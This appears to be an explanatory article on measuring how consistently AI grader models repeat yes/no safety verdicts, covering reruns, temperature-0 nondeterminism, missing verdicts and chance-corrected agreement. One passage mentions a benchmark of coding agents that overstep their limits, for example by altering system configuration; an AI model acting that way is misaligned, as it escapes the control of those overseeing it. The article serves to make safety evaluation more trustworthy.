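# Chance-corrected agreement for repeated yes/no verdicts by AI graders in safety evaluations

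## AI graders, repeated verdicts and what reliability means

A safety evaluation runs an AI system on a set of test cases and counts how often the system does something it should not, such as explaining how to commit a crime. People can read the outputs when the set is small, but for large sets many teams use a second language model, which receives the test case, the output and a written instruction, and returns a verdict. This second model, together with its prompt and settings, is called the grader (many papers say "judge" or "autograder"). In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied graders that read a safety policy and the record of an AI agent's actions and answer "safe" or "unsafe". They observe that benchmarks treat such verdicts as stand-ins for the truth, and that model rankings and deployment decisions are based on them.

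Suppose a team wants to know whether a new chatbot gives harmful help. It collects 200 items, each consisting of a prompt that seeks such help and the chatbot's response, and asks the grader whether each response gives harmful help. A "yes" counts as a flag. The team has decided beforehand that the chatbot passes if the grader flags 20 or fewer responses and fails otherwise.

Most of the 200 responses are easy to grade, because the chatbot either plainly refused or said something harmless. In one of the few hard cases, a user asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner noticing, and the chatbot declines but then describes how parental monitoring apps work.

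### Why a second run can differ from the first

A run is one pass of the grader over the whole set. If the team repeats a run with the same items, prompt and settings, some verdicts will usually change. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), a study of child-welfare records, gives this sampling as the reason two runs may classify the same record differently. That can happen even at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token.

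When the response is a flat refusal, "no" has nearly all the probability, so practically every draw gives the same verdict. Verdicts on the response about monitoring apps can vary more, because many graders write out some reasoning first. A first sentence that happens to be about the refusal may lead to "no", while one about the apps may lead to "yes".

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that graders in earlier rerun studies gave the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Verdicts can change even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Weng and colleagues ran five graders three times each on identical prompts at temperature 0 and compared every pair of runs. The two verdicts differed in 0.7 percent of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.8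 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier-scale model among the five, so a stronger model is not necessarily more consistent. One likely cause is that a provider's hardware can round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests it is processing, which can change which of two almost tied tokens is chosen. Providers also update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it, which can change verdicts when runs are days or weeks apart.

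Changes in verdict tend to cluster on particular items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders repeatedly picked the better of two answers on 29 tasks at temperature 1. On many tasks the verdict never changed, but eight tasks per grader had a flip rate above 20 percent, and the rate for GPT-4.1-mini reached 56 percent on one reasoning task. Those verdicts were about quality, not safety, but the 200 responses would probably split in a similar way, with many refusals whose verdicts never change and a few borderline cases whose verdicts do.

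Rerunning the grader is an easy way to find out how bad this is, since it needs no human labels. If the chatbot passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday with nothing changed, the team knows that the result of its rule depends partly on chance. A rerun also gives a baseline for other tests. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9 percent of its verdicts. It changed 6.8 percent with no rewording, so the higher figure is little evidence of sensitivity to wording.

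### Two runs in one table

With two runs, every item falls into one of four groups. Suppose the grader flags 20 responses in each run but flags only 10 responses both times.

| | Run 2: flag | Run 2: no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1: flag** | a = 10 | b = 10 | 20 |
| **Run 1: no flag** | c = 10 | d = 170 | 180 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | n = 200 |

Here a counts the items that both runs flag, b those that only the first flags, c those that only the second flags, and d those that neither flags. Two figures follow directly. The flag rate, q, is the share of all verdicts that are flags. There are 400 verdicts, two for each item, so

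q = (2a + b + c) / 2n = 40 / 400 = 10 percent.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two runs give the same verdict:

raw agreement = (a + d) / n = 180 / 200 = 90 percent.

The team could now truthfully report that the chatbot passed twice and that the grader's two verdicts matched for 90 percent of responses. Yet the second run flagged only 10 of the 20 responses that the first run flagged. The pass is also less certain than it sounds, because both runs flagged exactly 20 responses, the most allowed. The chatbot would fail if the team counted all 30 responses that either run flagged, and pass if it counted only the 10 that both runs flagged.

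With three or more runs, raw agreement is the average over all pairs of runs. An item with two flags and one "no" has three pairs of verdicts, of which one agrees, so it contributes one third. The term "self-consistency" is used loosely for several other measures, which can give different numbers. Norman and colleagues use it for agreement between the single runs and the majority verdict, which is two thirds for the same item. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, had already objected to this kind of measure in studies of human coders, because agreement with the majority on a yes/no question cannot fall below one half, however erratic the coders are. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), self-consistency instead means that a grader gives the same evaluation when the input is paraphrased or translated. A self-consistency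 figure is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of what was counted.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement concerns only whether two verdicts are the same, while reliability concerns whether the verdicts distinguish between items. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, who are preparing new reporting guidelines for health research, say that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Their paper, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026), defines reliability as the ratio of the variability between subjects to the total variability of all the measurements. This definition also fits graders fairly well if the items are treated as the subjects. Reliability is then the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between items, and the rest is noise.

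Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*, describe agreement as an absolute measure and reliability as a relative one, because the same amount of noise lowers reliability more when the items differ little. Suppose that about half of the responses in a second set of 200 are harmful and that the four counts are 90, 10, 10 and 90. The runs disagree on 20 items, as before, so raw agreement is again 90 percent. But the second run now flags 90 of the 100 responses that the first run flagged, compared with 10 of 20 in the original set. The grader is therefore far more reliable on the second set.

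Validity is how well the verdicts match what the grader is supposed to detect, which here is harmful help. Poor agreement limits validity. If each response either does or does not give harmful help, one of the two runs must be wrong wherever they differ, so the 20 disagreements in the table mean at least 20 wrong verdicts out of 400, an error rate of 5 percent or more. Good agreement, however, does not guarantee a low error rate. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two runs of one grader use the same model and prompt, so they share nearly all their prejudices.

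A grader that always chose the first of two answers would repeat its verdicts perfectly, but those verdicts would provide no information about the answers. Norman and colleagues found two clear cases of high reliability with position bias among graders that choose the better of two answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so a grader with no position preference would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect repetition, but the share of times it chose the first answer differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points.

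It also matters whom the grader agrees with. Medical researchers speak of intrarater agreement when one rater repeats the work and of interrater agreement when different raters do it, and a rerun of a grader belongs to the first kind. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, ranks the evidence: a coder's agreement with itself is the weakest, agreement between different coders is stronger, and agreement with a trusted standard is stronger still. (He adds that trusted standards are rarely to be had, which is true of harmful help as well.)

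AI graders can agree with themselves far more often than they agree with each other. In the study by Weng and colleagues, the five graders agreed with themselves on roughly 93 to 99 percent of verdict pairs. Two different graders agreed on between 63 and 88 percent of the same items, and the lowest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. If every item had one right answer, one of these two was wrong on each of the 37 percent of items where they differed, so at least one of them was wrong on more than 18 percent of items. Nobody could detect these errors from the two graders' self-agreement, which was 93 and 99 percent. Some of the disagreement surely arose because the items were ambiguous, since Weng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases for half of their sample from ASSEBench, one of their two benchmarks. For the same reason, their figures may not carry over to an ordinary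 evaluation set.

### Why flags are often rare

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so most responses in an evaluation that goes reasonably well are refusals or harmless answers. Agents that act on a computer show the same pattern. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports that some kinds of violation are very rare in some kinds of task. For example, an agent that only has to complete a function seldom touches the system's configuration or runs until it times out. Asking graders whether a response commits one specific violation lowers the rate of "yes" verdicts further. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) evaluated replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It split safety into seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, and its authors expected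 most of the graders' answers to be "no".

Flags are not always the rarer verdict. A grader may flag most items in a set of prompts that attackers have already refined against a weak model, and "safe" is then the rarer verdict and the one to watch. Difficult items are often a minority as well. Only about 10 percent of the records in ASSEBench are ambiguous, meaning that human annotators label them differently under a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues had to oversample them to have enough to study.

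When a grader is rerun, agreement on the many obvious items can hide disagreement on the few that matter. In the table, 170 of the 180 agreements are on responses that neither run flagged. Among the 30 responses that at least one run flagged, the runs agree on only 10. A high percentage of agreement is weak evidence of reliability by itself, because even a grader that flagged a random 5 percent of the items on each run would agree with itself about 90 percent of the time.

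### Where the coefficients came from

People who sort texts and interviews into categories ran into this difficulty long before there were AI graders. They first used raw agreement, which they called percent agreement. In 1954, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed a correction for chance that treats all categories as equally likely. In 1955, Scott objected that percent agreement favours schemes with few categories, and introduced pi, which estimates chance agreement from how often the coders used each category. Cohen's kappa (1960) makes that estimate for each coder separately. Krippendorff developed alpha, which is calculated from disagreement and allows for any number of coders and for missing verdicts. Carletta urged language researchers to adopt these methods in 1996, and Artstein and Poesio surveyed the results in 2008.

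Researchers then began applying these coefficients to AI graders. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models each judge three times whether a summary was consistent with its source. They reported alphas from 0.33 to 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues now recommend reporting a chance-corrected number as the main figure for any grader, but researchers do not do this consistently. The child-welfare study used kappa to compare its model with human experts, but plain percent agreement to compare the model's two classifications of about 15,000 records.

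## Deciding what to repeat

A repeat study keeps some things the same from run to run and changes others, and its agreement figure applies only to what the team changed. The team therefore has to decide what to change before it collects any verdicts. These are the usual options for the 200 chatbot responses.

| What changes between runs | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much do verdicts vary by chance alone? |
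| Sampling temperature | Would the grader be steadier, or give different verdicts, at another setting? |
| Wording of the grading prompt | Do verdicts depend on how the team happened to phrase its instruction? |
| Wording or language of the item | Do verdicts depend on anything besides the meaning of the item? |
| Model version | Can the team compare this month's results with last month's? |

### What each change measures

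Rerunning the grader with nothing changed provides the baseline for the other four comparisons, as it did when Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy. A single run of a new prompt cannot show which changes in verdict are due to chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that benchmark scores have the same problem, because one trial per combination of model and question cannot separate a real peculiarity of that combination from luck. Running each version of the prompt at least twice lets evaluators compare disagreement between versions with disagreement between runs of the same version.

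A grader that is steady under one prompt may still depend heavily on the wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two graders judged ten tasks 20 times under each of two prompts with the same meaning. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and task. Chance explains less of this difference than it would with single runs because each majority comes from 20 trials, but some of the majorities were probably narrow. Weng and colleagues found almost no effect of rewording beyond the noise for GPT-5.4-mini, so the effect seems to vary with the grader and the task.

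Teams sometimes change the prompt between repeats by accident. The 50 supposedly identical trials in *The Coin Flip Judge?* presented the two answers in random order, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first. The reported flip rates therefore probably include order effects as well as sampling noise. A yes/no grader sees only one response at a time, but evaluation software may still shuffle the examples in the grading prompt or insert the current date. Saving the exact text of every request makes such differences easy to find.

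Temperature mainly affects how much a grader's scores vary between repeats, and may not change its average score. In an experiment in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Yet the mean of the five scores ranked the responses about equally well at each temperature, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.88 with the intended order. Averaging evidently removed much of the noise, though the responses were also easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels. A team that collects one yes/no verdict per item has no repeats to average, so it should measure repeatability at the temperature it will use.

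Someone has to confirm that a paraphrased or translated item has kept its meaning before counting a disagreement against the grader. If a paraphrase makes a response more harmful, the grader ought to change its verdict.

Changing the model version changes the grader, even if the prompt stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors and that users should retune their prompts. Default settings change too. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that don't specify "effort", the setting that controls how much the model thinks, now run at medium, whereas they ran at high on Claude Opus 5. A team that only updates the model's name in its script would therefore change both the model and how much it thinks, and the results of a repeat study on the old grader would be weak evidence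 about the new one.

### Why verdicts can change at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0, also called greedy decoding, removes the random draws but not the differences in rounding, so verdicts can still vary by chance, though many teams assume they can't. A computer stores numbers to limited precision and rounds after each step, so the order of addition can affect a sum. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

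A language model adds many numbers to score each possible next token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition in fast graphics-card programs depends on the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many requests the server processes in one batch. A different order can change the last digits of the scores, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

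*The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts an argument by Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab that the variation usually comes from how the server batches requests, not from randomness in the hardware. Each calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which other requests are in the batch, so the result depends on how busy the server is. Teams that host their own grader can fix this with an optional mode of the serving software SGLang, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), in which the calculations give the same result whatever the batch size. Someone who rents a model through a provider's interface generally can't turn on such a mode.

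*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that the same request could produce different answers at temperature 0 even when requests were sent one at a time, so batches are not the whole explanation. The difference arose when the server reused stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, because it then processed fewer tokens at once. Graders seem quite exposed to this because every item in a run typically begins with the same long instruction, and the server may process that instruction in full for the first item and reuse the stored calculations for the rest.

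### Reruns of safety graders

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested these assumptions on aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed (the number that starts the random draws), so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. The verdicts on some items near the pass/fail borderline changed between identical runs. On the worst of these items, disagreement over 20 runs reached about 50 percent, roughly the maximum for a yes/no verdict.

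Tamba then made 690 calls to graders from two providers, at three model tiers and with five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 reduced the changes in verdict but did not eliminate them. Even when the software allowed only the most probable token, one or two of seven borderline items received different verdicts. Seven items chosen for being borderline cannot be used to estimate how often verdicts would change in an ordinary set. But the results show that these settings alone do not guarantee identical verdicts, and that it is worth checking the software's defaults before the first run.

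The option of lowering the temperature is also disappearing. Tamba notes that the setting is deprecated in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, says it ignores a temperature sent to Opus 4.7. A team that used this service to compare temperatures 0 and 1 on Opus 4.7 would unknowingly run the same configuration twice, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

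An older study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), gives a better idea of how often verdicts change on a large set. For about 2,300 pairs of responses, 11 graders decided which response was safer or whether they tied. When the runs were repeated at temperature 0, six graders changed less than 1 percent of their verdicts, including Mixtral 8x7B, which changed none. Command R and GPT-4o mini each changed 1.6 percent, GPT-4o 3.1 percent, Llama 3 70B 4.2 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 5.7 percent. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and the task was a comparison, although Weng and colleagues later found a similar range for yes/no verdicts.

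GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts, but the share of comparisons that each chatbot won moved by only 0.5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The same thing happened in the table of 200 responses, where each run flagged 20 items but the two runs had only 10 of them in common. A stable total may be enough for a team that needs only the total, but a team that plans to read the flagged responses or train on them needs stable verdicts on individual items.

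Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest that a changed verdict need not be a defect, since the grader may simply consider two responses about equally safe. That explanation is reasonable for a comparison that permits ties, but less reassuring for a yes/no question, where the team will record and count one of the two answers.

### Regrading responses or generating new ones

The chatbot is a language model too, so its responses also vary. If a team reruns the entire evaluation, a verdict may change because the chatbot wrote something different or because the grader judged similar text differently. To study the grader, the team should save the responses and grade them again. To measure how much the evaluation's final result varies, it should also generate new responses.

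Suppose that the chatbot flatly refuses the question about a partner's messages 80 percent of the time and gives the answer about monitoring apps the other 20 percent. The grader never flags the refusal, and flags the other answer half the time. If the team picks one response and grades it twice, the verdicts differ with probability

0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent.

If it generates two responses and grades each once, every verdict has a 10 percent chance of being a flag, so the two differ with probability

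2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent.

The chatbot's own variation accounts for the extra 8 points. More generally, let p be the probability that the grader flags a particular response to a given prompt. Provided that the draws are independent,

disagreement with new responses = disagreement with saved responses + 2 × Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p over the responses that the chatbot might write. A team can estimate both kinds of disagreement by generating two responses to each prompt and grading each response twice.

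Studies that generate new responses can find a lot of variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answer each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. This produced 70,080 responses, and a grader labelled each one as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label.

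Those percentages are high partly because of how Larsen counted. He counted a prompt as flipping if even one of its 20 responses got a different label, and those responses came from different temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1 percent of prompts flipped across five seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. Using three labels also raised the percentages. Across the four models, an average of 24.9 percent of prompts flipped, but this fell to 17.8 percent when Larsen merged partial help with compliance and to 11.4 percent when he merged it with refusal.

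Larsen also examined how reliable a single response is. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single label matched the majority label from all 20 responses in 92.5 percent of cases. When compared with the majority of five responses at the same temperature, it matched in 98.7 percent of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. These rates are all slightly too high because the single label is also counted in the majority vote.

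When a model gave the same response to a prompt all five times, any difference in the labels had to come from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 prompts, and the grader gave mixed labels on only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and the grader gave mixed labels on nine, or 5.8 percent. The grader alone therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen at temperature 0. The true number is probably higher, because this check leaves out every prompt whose responses differed by even one character.

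With the same prompt and settings, the same grader was much noisier on Qwen's responses than on Llama's, so an old repeat study of one system may not apply to another. A team should measure grader noise on responses from the system it is evaluating, and measure it again if that system changes much.

### How a study can overstate reliability

Evaluation software can often save a model's reply and return it whenever the same request is repeated. This saves money, but in a repeat study the second run then copies the first, and agreement is 100 percent. The stored calculations in *Same Request, Different Answer* are different because the server still generates a new reply. Signs of copied replies include reasoning that matches word for word at temperature 1, and a second run that finishes almost instantly or costs nothing. The team should turn off saved replies for the repeat study.

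Reusing a seed has a similar effect. Two runs with the same seed draw the same random numbers, so a grader that is close to 50–50 on an item may still give the same verdict both times. *The Token Not Taken* points out that a seed controls only the sampling, so rounding can still produce a few differences, and a handful of changed verdicts does not prove the runs were independent. Larsen used seeds 42 to 46, one for each repetition, which is the right approach where a provider accepts seeds.

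The choice of items can make the same grader look excellent or poor. *The Coin Flip Judge?* divides its 29 tasks into 14 "easy" ones with an average flip rate of 2.9 percent and 15 "hard" ones with 23.6 percent. The gap is partly a result of the paper sorting the tasks by flip rate, but a team that happened to test only the 14 easy tasks would still report a very steady grader. In a safety evaluation, flat refusals are the easy items, so the study should also include borderline responses. How many to add is a question of sample size.

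Missing verdicts are harder to notice. Graders sometimes fail to give an answer that the software can read. This is common enough that *A repo for evaluating Japanese LLMs*, a public collection of evaluation code, includes a script for cases where the grader omits its final score. A provider's safety filter may also block the request. Anthropic says that when Claude Opus 5.5 declines a request, the response has the usual status code for success and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A script that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal.

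Dropping these items is harmless if they are few and resemble the rest. Larsen excluded fewer than 0.1 percent of labels for this reason. But in other evaluations, the responses that trigger a safety filter are likely to be the most harmful. Suppose the grader of the 200 responses had failed to answer in one run or the other on 15 items, 12 of which would otherwise have been disagreements. Dropping all 15 leaves 185 items with 8 disagreements, and raw agreement rises from 90 to 96 percent even though the grader has become less useful. Recording a missing verdict as "no flag" can be worse, because an item the grader declines twice then counts as agreement that the response is safe.

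*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats whether the software can read a verdict, and what it does when it can't, as part of a grader's reliability. A team can keep "no verdict" as a third outcome, report how often it occurred in each run, and calculate agreement with and without those items. If the software reruns the grader until it gets a verdict, the team should count the extra attempts.

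### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research institute RAND that can run some of these comparisons. The tool uses a language model to create altered copies of graded items, lets people review and correct them, and then checks whether a grader gives the expected verdict on each copy. The paper tests four graders, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on several benchmarks. The table gives the graders' average scores on two that use yes/no verdicts: HarmBench, which covers harmful content in general, and FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety.

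| Change to the response | Verdict should | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | stay the same | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation (three tests) | stay the same | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | stay the same | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version with the same content | stay the same | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | change | 63% | 50% |

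The last test guards against a grader that keeps its verdict whatever the response contains, such as one that always answers "no".

Changes in formatting did more damage than paraphrasing on HarmBench but less on FORTRESS, though Dev and colleagues emphasise the HarmBench pattern. Each benchmark contributed only about ten original items, so a few odd responses could account for either pattern. Dev and colleagues call their results preliminary.

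The scores measure how often a verdict matched the expected label, not how often it matched the grader's own earlier verdict. A grader that misjudges a response and makes the same mistake on an identical copy loses points for stability, even though its verdict did not change. The lowest score for identical copies on HarmBench was 38 percent, for Llama 4 Maverick. Two runs that flipped a fair coin for every item would agree about half the time, so 38 percent probably reflects wrong verdicts more than changing ones. To measure repeatability, a team can still use the tool to collect verdicts, but it needs to compare the verdicts on the copies with one another.

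The tool can also edit records of an agent's actions. One language model plans the changes and another makes them, either adding a violation or bringing the record closer to what the grading instructions require. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this part because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its recorded score. On 16 records from the benchmark AgentHarm, Opus gave the expected verdict on 94 percent of the improved records but only 69 percent of those with an added violation. A rerun alone could not have revealed the missed violations.

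## Percent agreement and the agreement expected by chance

In the running example, two runs of the grader gave the same verdict on 180 of 200 responses, a raw agreement of 90 percent. Whether that is good depends on how often two runs would agree if their verdicts had nothing to do with the responses. We can work this out by imagining a random grader, which ignores what it reads and flags responses at a fixed rate.

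### How often a random grader agrees with itself

Suppose the random grader flags each response with probability q, as if it tossed a weighted coin. It flags a given response in both runs with probability q × q, and in neither run with probability (1 − q) × (1 − q). There is no other way for the runs to agree, so

chance agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

At the example's flag rate of 10 percent, this is 0.01 + 0.81 = 82 percent. On average, a random grader would produce these counts for the 200 responses:

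| | Run 2: flag | Run 2: no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1: flag** | 2 | 18 |
| **Run 1: no flag** | 18 | 162 |

The real grader flagged 10 responses twice, compared with the 2 expected by chance, so it was not flagging at random. But its raw agreement was only 8 percentage points higher than the agreement expected by chance. *Why kappa?* (2022), a blog post about rating studies, gives the same 82 percent for two people who each label a tenth of a set of photographs "quizzical" and have no shared idea of what the word means.

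The formula can also be written as

chance agreement = ½ + 2(q − ½)².

The squared term is zero when half of the verdicts are flags, and it grows as q moves away from one half in either direction. Chance agreement is therefore lowest, at 50 percent, when q is 50 percent. It rises to 68 percent at a flag rate of 20 percent and to 98 percent at a flag rate of 1 percent. (Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but for a fixed number of possible verdicts they lower it.)

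Flag rates in safety evaluations are often low enough for this to matter. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had three models grade HarmBench responses under various grading prompts. On average, Claude Sonnet labelled 7.9 percent of responses harmful, MiniMax M2 8.6 percent and GLM-5 14.2 percent. Random graders with those flag rates would agree with themselves about 85, 84 and 76 percent of the time. The models did not all use the same prompts, so the differences in flag rate may not be due to the models. Whatever the cause, no single chance level applies to everyone who uses the benchmark.

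Setting the formula equal to 0.9 and solving for q gives 5.3 percent or 94.7 percent. A grader that flagged either percentage of items at random, without reading them, would agree with itself 90 percent of the time, as in the example.

The calculation so far assumes a coin weighted to match the grader's own flag rate, but other choices are possible. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes three versions: a fair coin for everyone, a separate coin for each rater weighted to that rater's own rate, and one shared coin weighted to the pooled rate. In its example, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate recordings, and one calls 30 percent abnormal and the other 45 percent. The three versions give chance agreement of 50, 52 and 53 percent, so the choice makes little difference there. It matters much more when flags are rare, because a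 fair coin gives 50 percent at any flag rate, while the weighted coin gives 82 percent in the earlier example.

The shared coin suits reruns of one grader, because the runs are interchangeable and their flag rates should be about equal. Coefficients such as kappa and alpha differ partly in which coin they assume. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes Cohen's version as an "always guess" model. No real grader guesses on every item, and statisticians disagree about whether comparing graders with guessers is fair when nearly all verdicts are the same.

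### Ninety percent agreement at different flag rates

If raw agreement stays at 90 percent and both runs flag equally often, the 20 disagreements always split into 10 items that only the first run flags and 10 that only the second flags. Varying the flag rate changes only how the 180 agreements divide between items both runs flag and items neither flags.

| Flag rate | Items both runs flag | Items neither run flags | Chance agreement | Chance-corrected value | Positive agreement |
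|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 30 | 150 | 68% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 10% | 10 | 170 | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 6% | 2 | 178 | 89% | 0.11 | 17% |
| 5% | 0 | 180 | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0% |

The chance-corrected value is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the most that this difference could be:

chance-corrected value = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

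For the running example, chance-corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Vanbelle and colleagues find such values easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two runs disagreed on 10 percent of items, whereas random runs would disagree on 18 percent, so disagreement was 44 percent lower than expected by chance.

Positive agreement answers a more concrete question: if one run flags an item, how likely is the other run to flag it too? For a random grader the answer is simply q, because the second toss of the coin doesn't depend on the first. When the two runs have the same flag rate, the columns are linked by

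chance-corrected value = (positive agreement − q) / (1 − q).

In the 10 percent row, (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90 again gives 0.44. When flags are rare, q is small and the chance-corrected value is close to the share of flags that a second run would repeat. A team can therefore read a low value as a warning that many of its flags would not appear in a second run.

Raw agreement hides this because it is a weighted average. Vanbelle and colleagues show that it equals positive agreement, weighted by the flag rate, plus the corresponding agreement on unflagged items, weighted by the share of verdicts that are not flags. For the running example,

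0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 94.4% = 90%.

Agreement on flags contributes only a tenth of the weight.

If two runs each flag 5 percent of the items, they must agree on at least 90 percent of them. With 200 items, each run flags 10, so the runs disagree on at most 20, which happens when they have no flags in common. More generally, two runs with the same flag rate q, up to one half, agree on at least 1 − 2q of the items. For a grader that flags 1 percent of responses, the minimum is 98 percent.

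Chance alone could produce the slightly negative value in that row, so it is not evidence that the second run avoided the first run's flags. If each run flagged 10 of the 200 items at random, the runs would share half an item on average, and they would share none about 59 percent of the time.

A fixed pass mark for raw agreement is therefore much stricter for a grader that flags half of the items than for one that flags few. A grader with a flag rate of 50 percent and 90 percent agreement has a chance-corrected value of 0.80. To reach the same value, a grader that flags 5 percent of items needs 98.1 percent agreement, and one that flags 1 percent needs 99.6 percent.

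### Three meanings of "90 percent self-consistency"

With three or more runs, people who report a grader's "self-consistency" may mean any of these:

- **Pairwise agreement:** raw agreement, the average over all pairs of runs.
- **Unanimity:** the share of items on which all runs give the same verdict.
- **Majority share:** the share of runs that side with the majority verdict, averaged over items.

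A response that gets four flags and one "no" scores 60 percent on pairwise agreement, zero on unanimity and 80 percent on majority share.

All three are in current use. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories for five African communities, reports a grader's self-consistency as average pairwise agreement over three runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) defines self-consistency as the share of a model's answers that match the majority answer. Unanimity is also common and is sometimes called "consistency".

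The chance levels are far apart. For five runs of a random grader they are:

| Flag rate | Pairwise agreement | Unanimity | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 69% |
| 20% | 68% | 33% | 81% |
| 10% | 82% | 59% | 90% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 77% | 95% |
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 98% |

The unanimity column comes from q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵. For majority share, consider five tosses of a fair coin, which have 32 equally likely outcomes. Two of them are 5–0 splits, 10 are 4–1 and 20 are 3–2, so the average majority share is

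(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 69%.

A random grader reaches 90 percent pairwise agreement at a flag rate of about 5.3 percent, 90 percent unanimity at about 2.1 percent, and a 90 percent majority share at about 10 percent. The running example has a flag rate of 10 percent, so a 90 percent majority share over five runs would be no evidence that its grader was reading the responses.

Each extra run lowers the unanimity expected by chance but does not change the chance agreement between pairs of runs. At a flag rate of 10 percent, chance unanimity is 82 percent for two runs, 59 percent for five and 35 percent for ten. Unanimity figures from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

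The same verdicts can give quite different agreement figures depending on the measure. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0. All ten verdicts matched on 80 percent of the prompts, while pairwise agreement was about 94 percent, since 6.4 percent of pairs of runs disagreed.

With three runs and two possible verdicts, one measure can be converted into another, because every split item has exactly one agreeing pair out of three:

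pairwise agreement = unanimity + (1 − unanimity) / 3.

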